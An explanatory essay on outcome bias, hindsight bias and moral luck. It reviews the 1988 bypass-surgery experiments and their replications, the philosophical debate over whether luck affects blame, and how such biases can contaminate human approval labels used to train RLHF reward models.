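# Outcome bias and moral luck in judging actions, and what they do to reward signals learned from people

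## Good decisions, good outcomes and how approval becomes a reward

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. When two managers take the same risk with the same information, observers who know this still see the one whose product sells well as shrewd and the one whose product fails as reckless. Psychologists study this habit as outcome bias, and philosophers discuss its moral form as moral luck. It matters wherever people review past choices, as in malpractice suits and elections. It also matters in machine learning, because developers train AI systems on people's ratings of what those systems did.

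*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports experiments on how people rate decisions. In one example, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain, which also interferes with travel. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other.

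We can roughly assess the physician's choice by comparing expected years of life. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery, the operation offers a 92% chance of fifteen more years, an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8. Operating is better by this measure, though a man who cared above all about the next two years might reasonably refuse. The physician had all these numbers before the surgery, and they stay the same if the man dies. About eight in a hundred such patients would die, and the physician would have made the same choice for the same reasons in every case.

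Decision quality is how good a choice was, given the options, probabilities and stakes that the decision maker knew at the time. The outcome is what happened next. The decision analyst Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, said that "a decision is therefore a bet", and that its merit depends on the stakes and the odds. Good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes, and the reverse also happens, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

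### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and moral luck

Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out when the outcome adds nothing to what the judge knows about the decision's quality. A reader shows outcome bias if they have the full description of the bypass case, including the 8%, and think less of the physician's reasoning because the man died. Taking outcomes into account is not an error in itself, because a judge can sometimes learn something new about a decision's quality from its outcome. Some researchers therefore prefer the neutral term "outcome effect", which covers any influence of results on evaluations, warranted or not.

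Hindsight bias is thinking, once an outcome is known, that it had been more probable or foreseeable than it was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish it from outcome bias using the example of a risky operation that ends in death. Someone with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while someone with outcome bias thinks worse of the decision to operate or of the surgeon's competence. Hindsight bias requires only knowledge of the result, so good outcomes can seem inevitable afterwards just as easily as bad ones, whereas outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad.

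The two biases can work together. A reader who learns of the death may conclude that the risk was well above 8%, and a higher risk really would make the operation a worse choice. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, trace this chain for a driver who kills a child. The accident makes the harm seem more probable in retrospect, so the driver seems to have taken a substantial risk, and therefore seems negligent and more to blame. The mistake is in the first step, and the later steps are ordinary reasoning from that false premise.

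Baron and Hershey treated that chain as an indirect route from outcome to evaluation. They set out to find a direct route, in which the outcome changes the judge's rating of the decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Blank and colleagues instead treat the goodness of a result and its apparent foreseeability as separate things that a judge takes from the outcome, each of which can affect the evaluation by itself. They expect each account to fit some cases better than the other. The difference matters in practice because telling judges the true odds should block only the effects that depend on a mistaken probability.

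Resultant moral luck occurs when luck in how an action turns out seems to change how much praise or blame the agent deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) illustrates it with two would-be murderers. Both fire, but one intended victim trips and the bullet misses. Most people blame the successful killer more, although neither gunman controlled the stumble. That reaction conflicts with the control principle, the principle that people can be morally judged only for what was under their control.

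Moral luck concerns blame, whereas the two biases concern the quality of a decision and the odds. An observer can blame one of the gunmen more while recognising that they decided equally badly, and without misjudging the odds. Outcome bias and hindsight bias are also errors by definition, but moral luck, as the encyclopedia defines it, occurs only if the judgement that depends on luck is *correct*. Whether such a judgement is ever correct is a philosophical question that a survey of how people assign blame cannot settle alone. A relative of the dead bypass patient might say that the death had been coming all along, which would be hindsight bias. The same relative might instead make a claim about moral luck, with no obvious mistake in it, by granting that the physician knew the odds and chose well but holding that the physician now bears a guilt that a luckier colleague does not.

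### When an outcome is evidence

Since outcome bias requires that the outcome add nothing, the definition is only as clear as the account of what an outcome can add. Baron and Hershey gave that account by sorting information about possible outcomes and their probabilities according to who has it:

- Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew at the time of the decision.
- Judge Information is what only the judge knows at the time of the evaluation.
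- Joint Information is what both know.

In the bypass case, the 8% risk is Joint Information and the patient's death is Judge Information. If the physician had noticed that the patient was unusually frail but never recorded it, the frailty would be Actor Information. The actor and the judge may be the same person at different times.

Outcomes are fair evidence when they can reveal Actor Information. Suppose a hospital reviewer knows that a physician operated but not what risk the patient faced. The reviewer thinks it equally likely that the patient had the usual 8% risk of dying or was frail and had a 40% risk, which the physician knew. Judged by expected years of life, operating was a good choice in the first case and a bad one in the second, where surgery offered 0.60 × 15 = 9 years against 10 without it. If the reviewer then learns that the patient died, the probability that the physician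 made the bad choice should rise from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.08), or about 83%, because death was five times as likely in the second case. If the patient lived, it should fall to about 39%. The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* gives the same rule for courtrooms, where an outcome is probative to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's.

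If the reviewer then opens the file and finds that the risk was 8% and that the physician knew nothing further, the rating should stay where the file alone would put it. The chance of death was 8% whether the reviewer thinks running that risk was wise or foolish, so the death no longer supports one view over the other. Baron and Hershey compare this with drawing cards. Someone who knows nothing about the colours in a deck learns something about the proportion of red from each card drawn, but someone who knows the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing.

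The unknown deck also illustrates another legitimate use of outcomes, which is to improve the estimate for the next decision of the same kind. A run of deaths might show that the hospital's true rate is above 8%. That information can help physicians treat future patients, but it does not change how good the earlier decisions were, because the physicians who made them did not have it.

When the outcome is the only evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision. Baron and Hershey point out that governments set up inquiries after space-shuttle accidents but seldom investigate policies that went well. Judging by results works best when the actor knew much that the judge does not, especially if the actor has a motive to hide it.

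Knowing "everything the actor knew" is a demanding standard. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that once people know an event occurred, they are often right to raise their estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. One reason is that the judge may still lack some of the actor's information. A long-time railway employee, for example, has seen things on the track that no briefing for a jury can convey. The other reason is that a judge who has all the evidence can still be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. News that an exposed person developed the cancer is then good evidence for the first version, although the original data have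 not changed.

If Hedden is right, an outcome is irrelevant to judging a past decision only when the judge has both the actor's evidence and the probabilities that follow from it. The bypass case meets this standard because the 8% is given. Reviews of real decisions rarely include such a figure, so a lower rating after a bad result may reflect bias, a sensible guess about missing information, or both.

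### From approval labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, adjusting it to earn more of a numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions.

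Developers later applied the method to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

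An approval label is a person's rating of one behaviour, or choice between two, that developers use as training data. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the common forms. A rater may score one answer from 1 to 5, give it a thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers to the same prompt, or mark on a scale how much better one of them is. Developers often reduce the graded scale to a record of which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected. They can also turn ratings into choices by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. These choices are only comparative, so the label marks one answer as preferred even when both are wrong.

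A reward model is a model that developers train on approval labels to predict a score, which they then train another system to raise. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The standard link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

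If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of 1 point raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. The formula can also be used to work out the gap in scores from raters' choices. If raters choose A three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 points above B's. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Only the gap affects the predictions, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them.

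For each labelled pair, the training algorithm uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the rater's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, about 2.13. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over the whole collection, which moves the scores towards whatever best predicts the raters' choices. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

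In the last step, the system being trained produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People see few of these answers. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and the learned score replaced human judgement on the rest. That score is a single number, and slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list helpfulness and honesty among the qualities that a reward model compresses into it.

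Suppose developers train a system to advise physicians on operations. A rater sees the system's advice in the bypass case, learns that the patient died, and presses thumbs down. The advice may have been poor, the rater may have reasonably inferred some risk that the case notes left out, or the advice may have been sound and the patient was among the 8% who die from the operation. The label is the same in all three cases, and the training procedure uses it as a judgment of the advice. An outcome-contaminated label is an approval label that partly records luck but is used in training as a judgment of the decision.

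## The surgeon's decision: the experiments of 1988 and their replication

Baruch Fischhoff had demonstrated hindsight bias in earlier experiments. Baron and Hershey explicitly stated the bypass operation's 8% risk so that this bias would not explain any lower rating after the man's death.

### Five experiments

In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. Two were versions of the bypass case, identical except that the operation succeeded in one and the man died in the other. The students rated each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) through 1 (correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too) and 0 (both equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them "to evaluate the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it".

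Students rated the physician's decision to operate on the heart 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven such pairs of cases, the mean difference was 0.70. Each student rated both versions of every pair, which gave 140 comparisons. The success case got the higher rating in 44.3% of them and the lower rating in 9.3%, and the rest were ties. A smaller effect (0.48 points) appeared when the patient made the decision, so it is harder to explain the result by supposing that students credited physicians with private knowledge.

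Two of the pairs have a correct rating. In these, a physician has to choose between two tests for telling apart two equally likely diseases, one of which is much harder to cure. Each test is better at detecting a different disease. By the case's figures, either test leads to a cure for about 59% of patients, so the correct rating is 0. Students' ratings were close to 0 when the patient recovered (−0.07 and −0.22) and more than a point below 0 when treatment failed (−1.30 and −1.35). In these pairs, at least, most of the distortion came from the bad outcome.

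Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven still showed a significant outcome bias. Four of the eight said they had not used the outcome, and all four had rated the successes higher.

Experiment 2 repeated the surgery cases with 41 students and a finer scale, from 30 to −30. Students rated the decision to operate about 5 points higher after a success than after a failure when the physician made it, and about 4 points higher when the patient did. New cases described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician to treat it only if the probability reached 20%. The available X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. A positive result would have raised the probability to only about 17%, so the X-ray was pointless. Yet students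 rated physicians who sensibly skipped it at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer, while physicians who ordered it got 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. The students misjudged the decision itself, and the outcome also affected their ratings.

Readers of a medical story can always suspect that the physician knew more than they do. Experiment 3 therefore used money gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four gambles of this kind, ratings averaged 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

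The man also learned what the option he rejected would have paid. When he took the safe $200, his decision scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. These foregone outcomes changed scores by 5.0 points on average, about half as much as the outcomes people actually received.

Experiment 4 addressed the possibility that some students had thought they were supposed to rate the result, since people often call a decision "bad" when they mean only that it ended badly. At the end, Baron and Hershey asked everyone in writing whether the outcome should count and why. They excluded four students who said that it should and analysed the decision ratings of the 29 who said that it should not. Those 29 still rated decisions 2.9 points higher after good outcomes, on the scale from 30 to −30.

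The students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future, from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most. The instructions ruled out surgical skill as a reason for a lower rating, since hospital staff performed the procedure and the physician could not choose which of them did it. Even among students who thought outcomes were irrelevant to this prediction too, a good outcome raised the rating by 3.4 points. The effect was small, and 62% of the paired competence ratings were ties, but the luck of one operation should not have changed a forecast about future patients at all.

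Many of the participants who rejected the use of outcomes admitted they had probably used them. Most of these said they had not thought much about the matter until they reached the questions at the end. So they may have failed to apply a principle that they accept once someone raises it, rather than knowingly broken one they already had in mind.

In the first four experiments students saw both versions of a case, which might have hinted that the outcome mattered. In experiment 5, each of 111 students in a class on thinking and decision making, taught by the first author, saw only one version. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black. The other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The other student chose twice, switching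 decks after the first draw, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the results, the subjects said whether they would let this person make two more choices for them, at prices from receiving $5 to paying $5.

When the mystery deck came first, the loser was the better decision maker. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card raises the chance of another red from that deck to about two thirds, so a winner who then switches to the ordinary deck gives up better-than-even odds. A black card lowers the chance to about one third, so a loser is right to switch. But the subjects tended to trust winners more and losers less. After wins, 13 became more willing to let the other student decide and 1 became less willing. After losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The pattern was the same when the ordinary deck came first, with 5 more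 willing and none less after wins, and 2 more willing and 8 less after losses. About 60% of all the subjects did not change their answers.

### Why the outcome affects the rating

One explanation that Baron and Hershey tested is salience. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which was always an argument against operating, and people judging the decision may then give that argument too much weight. In Experiments 2 and 3, students rated the importance of arguments for and against each choice. One argument was that the operation might succeed, which would be better than ten more years in pain. If salience explains the bias, people who read about a success should give more weight to the arguments for operating.

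They did so when a physician chose surgery and when a gambler's chosen option won or lost. They did not do so when the patient chose surgery, when the case concerned the X-ray, or when only the rejected gamble's result differed. Outcome bias appeared in all of these cases, so salience can explain at most part of it. Baron and Hershey could not explain why the salience effect appeared for physicians but not for patients.

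Their main proposal was that people overgeneralise the useful rule that a bad result suggests a bad decision. People may learn the rule rigidly, perhaps from seeing others punished for reasonable choices that went wrong, and then apply it where they already know the odds. Some students in Experiment 4 defended the use of outcomes in these terms. No experiment tested the idea directly, and it does not easily explain the effect of foregone outcomes. The man with the safe $200 had the same result in both versions, so the rule would have to cover how a result compared with the foregone outcome as well as the result itself. That comparison is central to regret theory, an account of choice in which people weigh what they would get against what they would miss.

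People may also regard luck as a personal trait, as if some decision makers could sense what was coming. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Such remarks came from people who thought outcomes should count, and Baron and Hershey had excluded their ratings. In Experiment 5, a belief in lucky people would have been an obvious reason to hand over the next choice, but only one student who showed the bias mentioned the outcome as a reason. There is therefore little evidence for this explanation, although people can't always report what influenced them.

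Finally, judges may not believe what they read about the odds. Baron and Hershey accepted that this could have happened, but held that the effect would still be a bias unless the judge had good reason for the disbelief. The roulette case is the best evidence that disbelief is not the full explanation. A roulette wheel leaves much less room for hidden facts than an operation does, yet winning or losing affected judgments about twice as much, on the same scale, as the success or failure of an operation.

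### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases from Experiment 1 with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

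The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. The d was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, and by convention anything above 0.8 counts as large. Aiyer and colleagues calculated values of 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the 1988 experiments.

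Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so people on the whole still thought the operation slightly more right than wrong. Ratings of the physician were nearly twice as spread out after a failure as after a success, which suggests that some participants marked the decision down heavily while others hardly changed their ratings. Part of the larger gap for physicians may come from some participants' objection that the choice belonged to the patient. Ethical concerns of this kind were more common when the physician's operation had failed (29 people) than when it had succeeded (16).

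The replication also provides evidence on whether people who reject the bias still show it. After rating the decision, participants said on a five-point scale whether they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 answered "definitely not" or "probably not". Among them, the average rating was 1.71 for those who had read about a success and 0.96 for those who had read about a failure (d = 0.64). The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with the 1988 results.

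The small size of this group is as interesting as its bias. In 1988, 29 of the 33 students in Experiment 4 said that outcomes should not affect ratings of a decision. In 2023 the average answer was above 4 out of 5 in favour of counting them. (In their discussion, Aiyer and colleagues at one point describe the 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which reverses their own result.) Some participants in 2023 may have been thinking of *possible* outcomes, which any good decision has to weigh, or defending the rating they had just given. But if most participants meant what they said, they were applying their own standard, which differs from the one decision analysts recommend, and reminding them to be fair to the physician might change nothing.

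Aiyer and colleagues also looked for new explanations of the outcome bias. People who read about a success thought it more likely that most others would have chosen the operation, and this accounted for roughly 15% of the bias. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is tentative. Neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group that rated the bypass decision without learning the result, so these data cannot show how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

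### Does judging one case alone enlarge the effect?

The effect is likely to be larger when each person sees only one version. Someone who gave the successful operation a 1 may remember this when they reach the failed one, notice that only the outcome has changed, and write 1 again. Many of the students in 1988 reported doing this, and almost half of their paired ratings were ties. A person who sees one version has no earlier rating to match and no second case to compare. Most real reviewers also see only one version, because the patient either lived or died.

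Researchers who want both ratings from the same person can try to weaken that person's memory of the first rating. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a method in which people rate ten decisions, then rate them again a week later with different outcomes.

The best direct comparison, though, found almost no difference between the designs. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, gave the bypass case to students in Barcelona, in Spanish or in English, and found that using a foreign language did not make them less biased. In one experiment 176 students rated both versions, and in another 684 students rated one each. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gap between the ratings of the two versions among those reading in Spanish was 0.37 points when students rated both and 0.42 when they rated one. Among those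 reading in English, the gaps were 0.48 and 0.54.

Effects can also be large when the same people rate decisions with both good and bad outcomes. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a d of 1.69 for 46 people who rated parents' decisions this way. This d is not comparable with the 1.10 for physicians because it divides the gap in ratings by the spread of people's changes in rating, which is often smaller than the spread of the ratings themselves.

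Other features of the 2023 study may therefore explain much of its larger effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or hinted that it should matter. The study also used a single scenario and an older, more varied group of people. The 1988 figures come from so few students that the true effect could have been much larger or smaller than estimated.

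*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, found a result in between. It gave the physician's version to 2,058 American adults as one of many tasks in a long survey, and each person saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when it failed. About four weeks later the same people rated the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The people who learned that the operation had succeeded read that it kills 8% of patients, while those who learned that the man had died read 2%. The failed operation therefore had better odds but still got the lower rating. With equal odds the gap would probably have been wider.

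The table gives the average ratings of the physician's decision in the four studies. All used seven-point scales, so the gaps are roughly comparable.

| Study | Versions each person rated | People | Scale | Patient lives | Patient dies or operation fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Both | 20 | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Vives and colleagues, in Spanish | Both | 88 | 1 to 7 | 5.66 | 5.29 | 0.37 |
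| Vives and colleagues, in Spanish | One | 346 | 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 5.12 | 0.42 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | One | 345 | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | One | 2,058 | −3 to 3 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The effect has the same direction every time, but its size varies more than threefold, and the number of versions each person saw does not explain the difference.

### Judging oneself and judging trainees

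The experiments of 1988 asked people to judge others' decisions. Vives and colleagues also asked 159 people to judge their own. The participants imagined investing €5,000 through one of two brokers, whose chances of success were 54% and 43%. Twenty minutes later they learned they had gained or lost €750. Those who did the task in Spanish rated their choice 6.28 out of 7 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss. Those who did it in English rated theirs 6.36 and 3.92. People who had lost were also more likely to say they would switch brokers next time. The money was imaginary, but the result suggests that knowing one's own reasons for a decision does not protect against the bias.

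Professional experience does not seem to remove outcome bias either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 Dutch physicians who supervise trainees to grade the reasoning in six cases. In each, a trainee settled on one plausible diagnosis without considering or testing for another. For example, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered or turned out to have the missed condition. On the Dutch scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass, the physicians gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not.

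These cases are closer to real supervision than the bypass case, but they are a less strict test. The supervisors were not given a probability for the missed condition, so a bad outcome could reasonably have persuaded some of them that the condition had been a serious possibility rather than a remote one. A trainee would not have seen the outcome's influence in the supervisors' written comments. About 97% of the points they made concerned the diagnostic process, whichever way the case ended, but they made more negative points when it ended badly. When van Sassen and colleagues asked the supervisors to grade the trainees again after writing the comments, the scores did not change significantly.

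## Two careless drivers: the philosophical problem of moral luck

Marking down a trainee's reasoning because of bad luck is a mistake, but it is harder to say whether it is also a mistake to let luck affect blame. Many people would blame a careless driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, even if they knew that both were equally careless. Philosophers disagree about whether they would be right to do so.

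The modern debate began in 1976 with papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. In the later version of his paper, *Moral Luck* (1979), Nagel describes a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. A child runs into the road, the driver brakes hard, and his neglect of the brakes contributes to the child's death. He will blame himself for it. If no child had appeared, he would have had to blame himself only slightly, for missing the check. Yet he was equally negligent in both cases, and he had no control over whether a child ran out.

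Nagel finds the same pattern where the fault is greater. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement commits a much less serious offence than one who swerves into pedestrians. Nagel suggests that people seem to multiply the agent's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. This would explain why a faultless driver deserves no blame however terrible the accident, since zero times anything is zero. The formula is only rough, because taken literally it would also clear a careless driver who did no harm, and Nagel thinks this driver deserves a little blame.

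### Three claims that conflict

The problem is that three plausible claims about the drivers cannot all be true:

1. Two people deserve the same moral judgement if they differ only in matters beyond their control.
2. The driver who killed a child deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who met nobody.
3. These two drivers differ only in matters beyond their control.

The first claim follows from the control principle. Any two of the three claims are compatible, but together they rule out the third. For example, if only luck separates the drivers and luck cannot affect what people deserve, the drivers must be equally to blame.

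One could reject the control principle on the grounds that the two drivers are a counterexample. Nagel resists this because the principle keeps persuading us in new cases. We stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes when we learn that somebody pushed her, and we don't need a theory to tell us to. He also argues that the harsher verdict on the unlucky driver is more than a passing emotion. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, before getting back to the bathroom, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. The verdict depends on the outcome, but we can say in advance what it will be in each case. Nagel concludes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

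The drivers illustrate luck in results, one of four kinds that Nagel distinguishes. Circumstantial luck is luck in the moral tests a person faces. For example, a man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character and temperament. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine one's choices, which raises the problem of free will.

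Williams's best-known example of a risky choice is loosely based on the life of the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin is reasonably happy with his family and feels some responsibility towards them, but he leaves them to paint without knowing whether he will become a great painter. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Williams used the story to argue that even *rational* justification is partly a matter of luck. Gauguin's choice can be justified only if he succeeds, and his success is then part of the justification. A decision analyst would reply that the outcome doesn't change whether leaving was a good bet when he made it.

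Nagel grants that success may determine how Gauguin feels about his life, but asks why those feelings should count as moral. For a verdict to be moral, he argues, Gauguin would have to be able to say beforehand that leaving his family would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not. In a 1993 postscript, Williams accepted that the control principle is built into morality as people usually understand it. He concluded that such morality can avoid luck only by giving up its claim to be the supreme value.

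### The case for equal blame

Philosophers who deny that luck in results affects how much blame a person deserves have to explain why so many people think it does. Norvin Richards and Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, answer that people treat the result as evidence of how careless someone was. In real life, nobody knows that two drivers were equally careless, and an accident suggests that the driver was worse than average, just as a death may suggest that a physician took a risk that the file doesn't mention. On this account, people would blame the two drivers equally if they knew that the drivers were alike in everything but the result.

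This explanation works well for ordinary accidents, but less well for Nagel's example, in which the drivers are equally negligent by stipulation. Critics such as Darren Domsky maintain that we still judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, though how far people really do so is partly a question for experiments. If a camera showed that the driver who got home safely had been more reckless, the evidential argument would instead support blaming that driver more.

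Michael Zimmerman argues that the two drivers differ in *what* they are responsible for but not in *how* responsible they are. The driver who killed the child is responsible for a death as well as for neglecting the brakes, and the other driver only for the neglect, but Zimmerman holds that they are equally to blame. This explains the feeling that one of them has done something far worse, but it raises the question of why being to blame for more things should not make someone more to blame.

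Matt Talbert offered a possible answer in 2024, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same time. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in the other both were needed. Theories of causation disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger part in the death. We may need such a theory to work out what the assassins are responsible for, but it seems absurd that adopting a new one should change how much we blame them. So how much a person contributed to an outcome does not seem to affect blame. Talbert infers that the outcome does not affect blame either, since it could do so only through the agent's causal connection to it.

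Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, defend equal blame more fully. Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, and Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian's drive was the worse event, but one event can be worse than another without anyone being more to blame, as when one earthquake kills more people than another. They also agree that Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, but they argue that people are morally responsible for their actions only under some descriptions. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian's action could also be described as "preventing a cure", but we would still hesitate to hold him responsible for millions of deaths. So we cannot tell how much Brian is to blame just from the fact that his action was a killing.

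Enoch and Marmor then distinguish being blameworthy from being someone it is appropriate to punish, condemn or react to in other ways. Whether a reaction is justified depends on many things besides blameworthiness, including deterrence and the limits of what others can know. Brian may therefore deserve no more blame than Arnold even if there are good reasons to treat him more harshly. Enoch and Marmor challenge their opponents to find two people who differ only by luck and who clearly differ in blameworthiness itself, rather than in the results of their actions or in how they should be treated.

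Some philosophers reject this distinction because they think being blameworthy is nothing more than being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment. Enoch and Marmor answer that this reverses the explanation, since we resent people because they are to blame. They add that even this theory must rely on a few core reactions and exclude those, such as punishment, that also serve other purposes. The second reply supports equal blame only if the core reactions should be equal too. If the pedestrian's family may rightly resent Brian more than anyone may resent Arnold, then on this theory Brian is more blameworthy because of luck.

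In later work, Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess the quality of her decision given her situation, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that a moral version of this assessment is possible and worth having, partly because it predicts what people will do next better than a single result does. Defenders of Williams could accept this for the coach and still say that Gauguin's choice was different.

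The hardest problem for those who favour equal blame is where to stop discounting luck. If luck in results cannot matter, it is unclear why luck in circumstances or character should. Judging intentions instead of results doesn't remove luck, because a coughing fit can interrupt a decision to shoot just as a bird can block the bullet. Nagel warns that applying the control principle consistently shrinks the area of genuine agency "to an extensionless point".

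Zimmerman thinks people can be responsible because of what they would freely have done. In one of his examples, George kills Henry, while Georg does not kill Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and did not hear Henrik's insults. If Georg would otherwise have freely killed him, Zimmerman says, he is as responsible as George, although there is nothing he is responsible *for*. Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck* illustrates a difficulty with this view. Charles has never gambled recklessly, but he would have gambled away the family savings if he had lost his job. An angel tells his wife this, and she blames him for it. Charles, who still has his job and the savings, would find her blame unintelligible.

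Enoch and Marmor would rather draw a line, even a vague one, between what we control and what we don't. They admit their argument fails if we have no more control over our intentions than over where a bullet lands, but they think all of morality would then fail too.

### The case for unequal blame

Michael Moore observes that people resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks the control principle relies on an unusual sense of "luck". In everyday speech, a gunman who hits his target on a calm day has not been lucky just because no hurricane deflected the bullet. Moore agrees that freakish events should not affect blame, but he thinks the normal results of an action can.

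Moore's argument works only if his explanation is the best one, and his opponents offer several others. People may resent the unlucky driver because they suspect that driver was more careless, or because they infer greater guilt from the heavier legal penalty.

Michael Otsuka proposes replacing the control principle with the principle that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame. On this view, a driver who takes every precaution and still hits a child cannot be blamed at all. A driver who could have had the brakes checked but didn't has gambled, and how much blame that driver deserves may depend on the outcome. This matches our intuitions about both drivers and explains why luck adds to existing blame but never creates blame from nothing. The weak point is the comparison with gambling, because we may expect gamblers to pay their own losses without thinking that the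 losers gambled worse than the winners. The comparison therefore gives clearer support for making the unlucky driver answer for the death than for assigning that driver more blame.

Hartman tries not to rely on intuitions about the drivers, because the two sides dispute them. He imagines three assassins with the same plan. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills his target. According to Hartman, the most popular response to moral luck accepts that circumstances can affect blame but denies that results can. People who hold this view should agree that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, though only an allergy separates them. But Off-Target and Bullseye differ in much the same way. They too have the same plans and nearly the same mental states, and what each brings about depends on a voluntary choice.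 Hartman argues that if a sneeze can affect blame, that is evidence that a bird can too.

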